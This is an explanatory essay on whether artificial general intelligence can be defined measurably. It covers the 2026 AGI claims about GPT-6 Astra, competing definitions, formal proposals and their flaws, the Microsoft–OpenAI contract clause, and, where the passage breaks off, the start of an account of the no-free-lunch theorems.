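# Whether AGI can be defined measurably, and whether the transfer of human work to machines is a usable criterion

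## What people mean by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Researchers adopted the term around 2000 to distinguish such a machine from programs that do one thing, such as play chess. AGI has since become the declared goal of several large companies and a common subject of forecasts and policy papers. Most recently, some people have claimed that a product already on sale is AGI. People who use the term roughly agree on this definition but on little else. They disagree about how broad the machine's abilities must be, how well it must perform, which people it must match, and whether ability is the right criterion at all.

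### The claims of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate browsers, spreadsheets and other ordinary software much as a person does. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. "I think it might be about this model," he said at the press briefing, which he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an exchange from the trade publication The New Stack, in which Brockman was asked whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal weight) and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

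A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wrote more bluntly on social media that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, put the number of Nvidia processors behind Astra at more than 100,000, with another 400,000 to come. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such declaration of the year; in the first, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out multistep jobs on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had meanwhile said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported Altman's remark alongside his colleague's.

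The AGI Society, a scholarly association with its own conference and journal, reviewed the statements a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold. That matters more than whether they were too optimistic, because without a threshold nobody can say what evidence would have shown either man to be wrong. It was also unclear which machine the claim covered. Within days OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, but the company said that a stronger internal model had produced it and that Astra had only formalised and checked it afterwards. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of the one on sale.

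Brockman cited one piece of evidence, Astra's results on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. A task, in this field, is a piece of work with some way of telling whether it has gone well, such as adding two numbers, translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other or with people. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. The foundation that runs the benchmark called this meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

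Specialists who spoke to Information Age were sceptical for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He added that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that a high score on a benchmark shows strong performance on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by.

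Johnson concludes more than her reason supports. If no definition is stable enough to support the claim, none is stable enough to support the denial either, and the sensible response is to ask the speaker what he meant. Walsh's standard is demanding. It requires all human cognitive capabilities, and a single childish failure is enough to disqualify a system. Brockman never accepted that standard, so he and Walsh could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

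An operational definition would settle that sort of quarrel, because it states a procedure by which anyone can decide whether a thing falls under it. Two people may disagree about whether a mineral is "hard", but they can check whether it scratches glass and get the same answer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman recalled reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and admiring how Turing sidestepped an ill-defined question by offering "an operational definition". Under that definition, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell it from another human in conversation. When the interviewer then asked about AGI, and suggested that the mark of it might be a system that keeps on learning, Brockman did not offer an operational definition. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and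 said that people have their own definitions. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, he said, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". His own standard is whether a system behaves as one would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn and adapt to its user's needs, so the result depends on the expectations of whoever applies it.

### Where the term came from

The ambition to build artificial general intelligence is decades older than the term. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", tell a joke and have a fight. The term appeared in 1997, in a paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,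 reproduces his definition in its background paper *AGI*. Gubrud meant systems whose complexity and speed "rival or surpass" those of the human brain, which can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and which are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

That one sentence already contains much of the later argument. Gubrud first compares a machine with a brain, then describes a mental ability, and finally turns to whether the machine could be used wherever an operation now needs a person. Only this last part comes close to something an observer could check without a theory of the mind. Gubrud was writing about security and had a practical reason to include it, since a general staff cares more about whether a machine can run the supply lines than about how its complexity compares with a brain's.

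The term became popular in the 2000s through a small group of researchers who thought their field had become too unambitious, rather than through Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel recalled in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s people took anyone who spoke of building "real thinking machines" for a "nutcase". In the early 2000s, he was preparing a book of essays on such machines when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for the title. The phrase clearly contrasted with systems like IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that people used "AGI" to get back to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines.

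Others considered the term an insult. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Germany, described it as "a pejorative" that divided her colleagues into those seen as doing meaningful work and those seen as wasting their time on games. She also notes that several of the projects dismissed as frivolous, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

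OpenAI put a definition of AGI into the charter it published in 2018, and METR lists Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek among the other developers that have said they intend to build it. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI". Minsky's machine could grease a car, but most later definitions leave out physical work. Robots continued to have trouble with doorknobs and laundry while computers improved quickly at mathematics, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, in which what is easy for people is hard for machines, and often the reverse. Mitchell observes that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

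### What the definitions ask for

The most common kind of definition compares the machine with the human mind. According to METR, the standard definition of AGI is a hypothetical machine able to "match or exceed human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". OpenAI has at times used a looser version, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded by asking which humans the systems would be smarter than, at what, under what conditions, and with which tools.

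A second approach is to judge a system by how it acquires its abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark Brockman cited, describes its aim, in the AGI Society's wording, as measuring progress toward "systems capable of acquiring new skills efficiently". Two translators might get the same mark in the same examination, one after six months of study and the other after ten years. The difference may not matter to someone hiring a translator, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which of them will learn the next language faster. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, applies this to current models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. It would have read far less than a person has, and would still learn and reason much better than people do. On his view, a model could pass every existing examination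 without being truly intelligent.

Another definition is based on work. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* on the day of the launch, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This compares performance at jobs rather than minds, so different evidence counts. Johnson objects that the definition builds in a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that it favours productivity over care, responsibility or ethical judgement. She is right about the value judgement, but whether it disqualifies the definition depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what will happen to employment has good reason to look at what employers pay for.

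The last family of definitions considers only the machine's effects. METR records two such proposals: that AGI is a system that generates $100 billion in profits, and that AGI has arrived when the world economy grows by 10% a year, a figure that comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. A related term, transformative AI, refers to systems that bring about "societal change comparable to the industrial revolution". Effects are comparatively easy to observe, at least in hindsight, but they depend on much besides the machine. A narrow product could earn $100 billion if enough people wanted it, and a machine that could do every job would add nothing to growth while its owner kept it unused.

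One system can therefore meet some of these definitions and fail others, even when each is applied correctly. The differences also matter for regulation. Several governments mention AGI in strategies and policies, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit all of the definitions is "simply impossible".

### Breadth and level of performance

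Separating how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them clears up some of the confusion. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else. Similarly, a chess engine is superhuman at chess but cannot play other games. The first large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, could by contrast attempt poems, recipes, legal summaries and code, but did most of these badly.

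Suppose a calculator beats everyone alive at three of a hundred varied tasks and cannot start the rest, while an early language model can attempt ninety but does most of them worse than a competent adult. Which is closer to AGI depends on how much weight is given to breadth relative to skill, and a single overall score builds in that decision without showing it. A 2023 framework from Google DeepMind rates breadth and skill separately. It grades performance from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and classes systems as either narrow or general. It rated the chatbots of the time as "Emerging AGI", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. However, the framework did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must perform to count as general.

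Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws a more radical conclusion from the same distinction. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, and he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had already argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was here. They take "general" to mean breadth and treat level of performance as a separate matter. In their view, language models have that breadth because they do things that nobody directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas explains that predicting the next word is an unusual kind of narrow task. To do it well over all kinds of text, a system has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, so the range of requests one can put to it "becomes open-ended". He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity.

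Humans seem to be a counterexample. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and reasoning are separable in humans. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but sees no clean separation between the two in language models. His reply is reasonable within the scope of his claim, which was only about what happens when a machine learns language.

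The step from "open-ended" to "general" is weaker. The even numbers are infinite but leave out every odd number. Similarly, a model might respond to an unlimited variety of requests and still be unable to do whole classes of things that any adult can do, such as learn a new job over several months or find the fuse box in an unfamiliar house. The position also dates AGI early because it leaves out the level of performance, which Gubrud's definition ("rival or surpass") and OpenAI's charter ("outperform") both include. Anyone may use the word this way, and it has the merit of keeping to what the "G" stands for. But AGI in this sense arrived without most employers noticing, so the word no longer refers to the event that investors, governments and worried employees have been asking about.

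Some psychologists reject even the idea that intelligence is general. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American. Different problems call for different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor long-term planners. However, people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, which many researchers attribute to a common "g factor". Critics such as Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison reply that the tests behind this finding reflect the values and conditions of a particular culture. Gopnik's objection applies mainly to the idea of a single underlying faculty. A person or a machine might still do many different things using many different abilities, and a definition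 that counts tasks does not have to identify those abilities.

### Superintelligence and consciousness

People often say "AGI" when they mean one of two other things. One is artificial superintelligence, a system that is better at intellectual tasks than the most skilled people. Early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason for machine ability to stop at the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," as Goertzel puts it. But a machine about as capable as an average office worker across the whole range of office work would be AGI on several of the definitions above and still far from superintelligence. Goertzel's verdict on Astra shows how easily the two standards get confused. He finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Both findings would count heavily against calling it a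 superintelligence, but the first comes close to meeting the standard for a machine that is supposed to match a person.

The other is consciousness, or whether the machine experiences anything. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now ask about AGI really want to know whether the machine has a soul. The definitions above concern what a system can do, how quickly it learns or what happens to the economy, and none mentions experience. The DeepMind researchers deliberately limited theirs to what a system can demonstrate, whatever the process behind it. Under every one of these definitions, two machines that behaved identically would be classified the same way, even if only one were conscious.

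## What a measurable definition has to specify

Critics often complain that AGI has no measurable definition and leave the matter there. Spelled out, the complaint is an argument in four steps.

1. A definition is measurable only if competent people who apply it separately to the same system get the same answer.
2. To get an answer about how general a system is, they must settle which tasks count, how much weight each task carries, which people the system has to match, how well it has to do, what resources and help it may use, and who gives the verdict.
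3. The definitions in common use leave several of these matters open.
4. Reasonable people fill the gaps in different ways, and for today's systems the differences change the answer.

If all four steps are true, the common definitions are not measurable as they stand. Anyone can fill the gaps by stating their choices, so it does not follow, as some critics conclude, that nobody could ever measure AGI. The fourth step also holds only for systems that do some things superbly and others badly. However one fills the gaps, a pocket calculator would fail, and a machine that beat the best specialists at every kind of human work, cheaply and without help, would pass.

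### The charter, item by item

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more specific than most definitions, so it makes a fair test case.

"Economically valuable work" narrows the tasks to those somebody would pay for, but it does not specify which tasks count. A nurse is paid for tasks that a daughter does for her father without pay. Physical work seems to be included, since people pay plumbers. Yet Fortune (2025) restated the definition as a system that can perform most economically valuable "cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". That paraphrase leaves out physical work and lets a machine qualify by matching people, whereas the charter requires it to outperform them.

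If a definition of AGI requires a machine to outperform people at "most" work, it has to specify how to weight different kinds of work. In a hypothetical country of 100 workers, 60 are carers and builders who earn $30,000 a year and 40 are office staff who earn $90,000. A machine that outperforms all the office staff and none of the others has surpassed only 40% of the workers. But the office staff earn $3.6 million of the country's $5.4 million in wages, so if work is weighted by pay, the machine outperforms people at two-thirds of it.

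The comparison group, "humans", could mean the average person now doing the job, the best person doing it, or an average adult who has never tried it. Few adults can draft a contract, so a system might easily do better than the average adult and still do worse than every lawyer. "Outperform" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to quality or cost. A program that translates slightly worse than a professional, at a thousandth of the price, outperforms the professional only if cost counts.

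The charter's only condition on resources and help is that the system be "highly autonomous". This suggests that a system needing constant correction would not qualify, but it leaves open whether an hour of checking a day is too much, and it sets no limit on the resources the system may use. The charter also doesn't say who decides whether a system qualifies.

Other wordings do worse. OpenAI's looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", which also appears on its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, leaves all six matters open. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has collected several more, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: "A system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". The word "all" makes weights unnecessary, because a system fails if it lacks even one capability. But applying this definition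 requires a complete list of human capabilities, and no such list exists.

### Two systems and more than one winner

A measurable definition has to specify how scores on different tasks are combined, because that choice can change which system ranks higher. Suppose examiners agree on the tasks and on the marks, out of 100, for two systems. System A scores 90 on desk tasks and 20 on physical ones, while System B scores 60 on both. If desk tasks get a weight of 0.7 and physical tasks 0.3, A leads by 69 to 60. If both count equally, B leads by 60 to 55. If a system is only as general as its weakest score, B leads by 60 to 20.

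The systems tie when desk tasks carry four-sevenths of the weight, about 57%. Two people who give desk tasks 55% and 60% of the weight nearly agree on what matters, yet they would rank the systems in opposite orders. Averaging also assumes that ten points on the desk test are worth ten on the physical test, and nothing in either test makes that true.

The result also depends on which people the systems are compared with. Suppose a typical adult scores 50 on both kinds of task and a trained professional scores 85 on both. With desk work weighted at 0.7, A outperforms professionals at most of the work, while B outperforms them at none of it. B outperforms the typical adult at both kinds of task, but A does so only at desk work. Advocates of A and B could each quote a definition close to the charter's and claim that only their own system meets it.

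### AGI as a relation

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) proposes that "general", like "taller", is a relative term, and that "this system is AGI" is incomplete until the speaker says what it is relative to. The complete form is AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). *A* is the system, *T* is a family of tasks, and *μ* weights each task by the probability that it comes up. *Π* is the rule for scoring performance, and *B* is a budget that covers computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use.

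A system counts as AGI relative to these if it satisfies nine conditions. Five are core conditions: breadth, adaptation within a task, transfer from earlier tasks to new ones, the ability to combine tasks, and robustness when a task changes slightly. The other four are autonomy, beneficial use of tools, well-calibrated confidence and respect for constraints. Breadth, for example, means that on a task drawn at random according to *μ*, the system reaches a set mark with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure rate. The formula doesn't refer to people, but an examiner may set the mark at the level of a median adult or a Nobel laureate, so the comparison group from the list above is part of the choice of mark.

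Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on the weights by taking a task the system does well and one it does badly, and putting all the weight first on one and then on the other. A and B make the same point with less extreme weights. (Majumdar also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, the subject of the next section, to argue that the idea of a general learner has the same gap.)

The exception is a definition that requires a minimum score on every task, which needs no weights. By one of Majumdar's theorems, the lowest average a system can get on a finite list of tasks, under any weighting, equals its score on its worst task. That score is 20 for A and 60 for B, so B meets a standard of 50 under every weighting, although Majumdar takes the theorem to rule out any standard of average performance that holds whatever the weights. The definition still needs a fixed list of tasks, because someone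 could always add one that B fails. Majumdar rejects such worst-case standards for this reason.

Majumdar claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the weights given to tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI, provided it fails at least one task. The proof replaces part of the examination with that task until the failure rate is too high. Suppose the rules allow 5% failures and the system fails 1% of the time. If the examiner replaces a share *s* of the examination with the failed task, the failure rate becomes 0.01 × (1 − *s*) + *s*, which exceeds 5% only when *s* is a little over 4%. A change of 1% or 2% is therefore too small, even with the worst possible task. Majumdar's theorem covers changes larger than the allowed failure rate, so "arbitrarily small" does not follow from it. The phrase is true only of a system exactly at the limit, or of a standard that allows no failures.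 A system whose failure rate is below the limit keeps its status under any change smaller than the difference.

A related theorem on robustness has the same flaw. Majumdar argues that a system is not robust if some alteration, such as rewording the questions, hurts its performance on any share of the tasks. The last step of the proof works only if the allowed failure rate is zero. If rewording hurts 1% of tasks and the rules tolerate 5%, the system satisfies the condition as Majumdar wrote it. Real systems can still fail badly, because the move from an examination to a workplace may change far more than 4% of the tasks. But the size of that change has to be measured, since the theorem does not show that a system fails to be robust when a change affects only a tiny share of tasks.

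Majumdar's last major claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI, including any procedure that a system runs on itself. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The difficulty arises because some programs run for ever, and no program can always identify them. Majumdar's agents, however, work within a fixed budget and then stop, so an examiner can run one on every task in a finite list and record the scores. If the supply of tasks is endless, a random sample will usually do. A system that succeeds at 980 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks very probably has a true success rate between 97% and 99%, which is enough to show that it meets a 95% standard.

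Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a test that is right about every conceivable agent. A usable test doesn't have to meet that standard. A driving examiner only has to judge the person in the car, and driving tests work despite occasional errors. Majumdar's further conclusion, that a system could not sensibly improve itself in repeated steps while checking its own generality, therefore holds only if those checks must be certain. Majumdar also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors", which is a fair criticism only of forecasts that don't specify tasks, weights or a budget.

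### How existing definitions score

One can grade existing definitions by how many of these details they supply. Aguilera Briones (2026) did this in June in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using design science, a method in which the researcher builds a tool for a stated purpose and then checks whether it serves that purpose. Here the purpose was adjudication, meaning that independent evaluators should be able to settle whether a given system qualifies as AGI.

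Aguilera Briones scored each definition on five criteria. Operationalizability is whether the definition yields a test whose outcome competent parties would accept. Generality is whether it requires breadth across domains fixed in advance, or success under conditions the system was not prepared for. Explicitness on autonomy is whether it states if the system must act independently, and either answer is acceptable. The reference standard is the person or level the system has to match. Procedural stability means the same rule gives comparable results over time.

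| Family of definitions | Operationalizability | Generality | Explicitness on autonomy | Reference standard | Procedural stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority (matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks) | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Capability ontology (Google DeepMind's levels) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
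| Psychometric parity (matches a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (learns unfamiliar tasks, as in the ARC benchmarks) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Deflationary (no shared definition is available) | low | – | – | – | – |

No definition in the table scores high on stability. The ARC benchmarks show why. Their makers replaced the first version with a harder one, openly and for good reasons, but a score on the second version doesn't mean the same as a score on the first. Along with the tasks and their weights, a definition therefore has to specify what happens to old verdicts when someone revises the test.

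An audit alongside the scores covers who wrote each definition, who gains from its verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rule. The charter does poorly on this audit. The company that wrote it has financial reasons to want AGI declared sooner, to attract investment, and later, to avoid regulation. There is also no certifier and no way to appeal.

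Aguilera Briones then applied the tool to the familiar claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance can support this claim if one accepts the chosen tasks. The claim fails under the psychometric definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, because that definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities and the systems tested in 2025 had serious deficits in long-term memory. Those systems are now old, so we can infer little about Astra from their results. But for any system, two people who both say "a well-educated adult" can mean different standards.

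The scores deserve less trust than the questions behind them. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the grades, and concedes that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would agree. No company or researcher proposed the sentence that represents the lowest-scoring family, which received four "low" marks. Aguilera Briones put it together from recurring phrases, so its vagueness is partly the result of that reconstruction. A more specific performance definition could require a system to beat the median adult on at least 90% of a published list of 500 tasks from twenty occupations, with each task counting equally, without human help and for less than $10 a task, as judged by an outside laboratory. This definition would score well on nearly every criterion. It would be measurable even if it were a poor account of intelligence, so the problem is how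 people usually word performance definitions.

### Whether the choices can be neutral

Somebody has to choose the 500 tasks, and another person would choose different ones. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that such choices always involve values because intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is also a thick concept, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and implies that its condition is good. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise partly expresses approval of it, so evidence alone cannot settle which behaviour should count.

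A measurable definition of AGI has to specify which tasks count, how much each one matters, and whom the machine is compared with. Google DeepMind leaves physical tasks out of its framework without explaining why, though a test of making coffee is no harder to specify than a test of writing an essay. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in their 2023 essay that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, they acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. They must therefore have ranked those abilities below translation or writing code, but they gave no reason for the ranking. Most tests compare one machine with one person, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity, which is a far higher standard.

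The critique convincingly explains where definitions come from, but it does not show that a definition built on values cannot measure anything. The decathlon's scoring tables depend on a judgement about how many centimetres in the long jump are worth a tenth of a second in the 100 metres. Different tables would sometimes produce a different champion, but once the tables are fixed, every official who adds up the points gets the same winner. Similarly, people can dispute the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for A and B when somebody proposes them, but the weights are definite once they are fixed. The critique does show that whoever proposes the weights has to justify them, and that calling them technical is not a justification.

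Some of the same critics, with a larger group, have since drawn a stronger conclusion in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes six traps that the pursuit of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides that people are pursuing different things. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers use a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. The paper recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals and give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing them.

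They also consider the obvious reply that the field should keep AGI as its goal and define it better, and they admit that careful work such as DeepMind's avoids some of the traps. They reject the reply mainly because they think the word now has so much cultural significance that no definition will stop interested parties from projecting hopes and fears onto it. The events of September 2026 are some evidence for that. When Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI, he used none of the careful definitions that had been available for years. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", but that is at least as contestable as AGI and much harder to measure.

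### A vague word from far away and from close up

Toner reached a similar verdict in 2026 for a different reason. She accepts that fuzzy concepts can be useful, and gives love and justice as examples, but thinks AGI has become less useful as systems have moved closer to it. She pictures AGI as a cloud of related ideas. Twenty years ago every existing system was far outside the cloud, so the term gave a useful direction even though nobody knew exactly where the edges were. Because machine abilities have since improved unevenly, today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others', and the term no longer gives a direction. If abilities had improved evenly, all the definitions might have been met at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered.

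The problem, as she describes it, is that three people can use the word in one conversation when one means a 2025 chatbot with tools, another a machine that could run civilisation without us, and the third a conscious copy of the human brain. She would have speakers name the milestone they care about. Somebody worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and somebody worried about employment could talk about AI that adapts as well as people do. A third milestone on her list is AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. These are better starting points for a discussion, but they still have to be made measurable. "As adaptable as humans" needs a comparison group and a list of situations, just as the charter does, and "fully automated" needs a rule about how much supervision is allowed.

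In *What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser answered people who said that nothing useful could be said about something so ill-defined. He pointed out that people had done useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. An engineer trying to keep a car in its lane does not need to know how much driving a car must do by itself to count as self-driving. That question becomes pressing later, when an insurer or a regulator has to treat one car differently from another.

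Muehlhauser also warns against rushing to a precise definition. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Beating a grandmaster is a clear test, but machines passed it without becoming general. Muehlhauser admits that in the 1960s he might well have made the same mistake about a driverless car. Google's cars relied on what he calls "cheats", such as detailed, pre-made maps of almost every road. In both cases the vague idea of general intelligence was a better guide than the exact test, because people could see that the machine that passed was not what they had meant.

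Muehlhauser and Toner disagree less than they seem to. He expected to choose a new working definition as AGI drew nearer, and she thinks it is now near enough that the word no longer works. The argument that a definition can stay vague holds for research, where a rough direction is often enough. It doesn't help people who have made something else depend on the exact moment AGI arrives, as two companies did with billions of dollars at stake.

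### The clause in the Microsoft contract

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once AGI arrived.

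For years outsiders did not know how the contract defined AGI, until the 36-page agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's phrase with "systems" changed to "a system". The change could matter a great deal, because a collection of specialised programs might qualify together under the plural, whereas the singular requires one system to outperform humans at most of the work. The contract kept all the other gaps in the charter's wording. They were more dangerous there because, as Fortune reports, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early.

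The next version defined AGI by profit instead of work. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an agreement from the previous year that the companies had not disclosed. As Willison quotes the report, AGI would be achieved only once OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early backers the maximum they could claim, about $100 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on its early investments.

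The profit test doesn't work as an account of general intelligence, but it makes some sense as a contract term. It protects the investors by keeping the agreement in force until the technology can pay them what they were promised, and accountants on both sides can verify profits. But the test requires only the ability to generate $100 billion, not actual earnings of that amount, so the two companies could have argued for years about what OpenAI's systems might earn if marketed properly.

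On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it and Microsoft had changed their agreement so that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the standard they would apply. In February 2026, according to Willison, the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

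A panel can be a respectable solution, because a trusted judge can make up for a vague rule. Courts decide every day whether a driver took "reasonable care", a phrase no more exact than "highly autonomous", and people accept the verdicts because the judge has no stake in them. But a panel cannot easily give advance notice of how it will rule. Until the experts had ruled on a case or two, neither company could have told its shareholders how close the end of the revenue share was, and this panel would probably have ruled only once.

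Six months later the companies stopped relying on the term AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, and notes that the published documents do not explain the change or show whether the panel still has any function. The companies spoke of simplicity and "greater predictability". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that Altman published new company principles that month, which put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter had.

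We can only infer the companies' motives, but the direction of the changes is clear. The terms relied first on a description of what a machine can do, then on a sum of money, then on a group of experts, and finally on dates. Each change made the criterion harder for parties with opposed interests to dispute, but also less related to general intelligence. Researchers can work with a definition whose boundary is unclear, because a wrong guess does little harm and later evidence may correct it, but the parties to a contract have to agree on an exact boundary before either knows which answer will suit it. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, nothing in the published terms depended on whether he was right.

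## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Majumdar's argument that "general" is incomplete without a weighting of tasks draws partly on the two no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved one for machine learning. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the other for search, which means finding a good solution among many candidates. The theorems prove a version of the claim they are often cited for, that no method of learning is better than any other, but only under certain conditions. Most of the disagreement over what the theorems mean is about those conditions.

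A target function is the true rule that assigns an output to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to every possible email. A learner is a procedure that takes some inputs with their correct outputs and guesses the outputs for the rest. Wolpert proved that all learners have the same error rate on unseen inputs, meaning those not among their examples, when each prediction is counted as right or wrong and the error rate is averaged uniformly over all target functions. A uniform average counts every possible target function equally, however orderly or chaotic it is.

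### Eight functions

Suppose a target function assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. A learner sees the outputs at *a* and *b* and has to predict the output at *c*. If the two outputs are equal, a rule called Continue predicts the same output, and a rule called Reverse predicts the opposite. If they differ, both rules predict 0.

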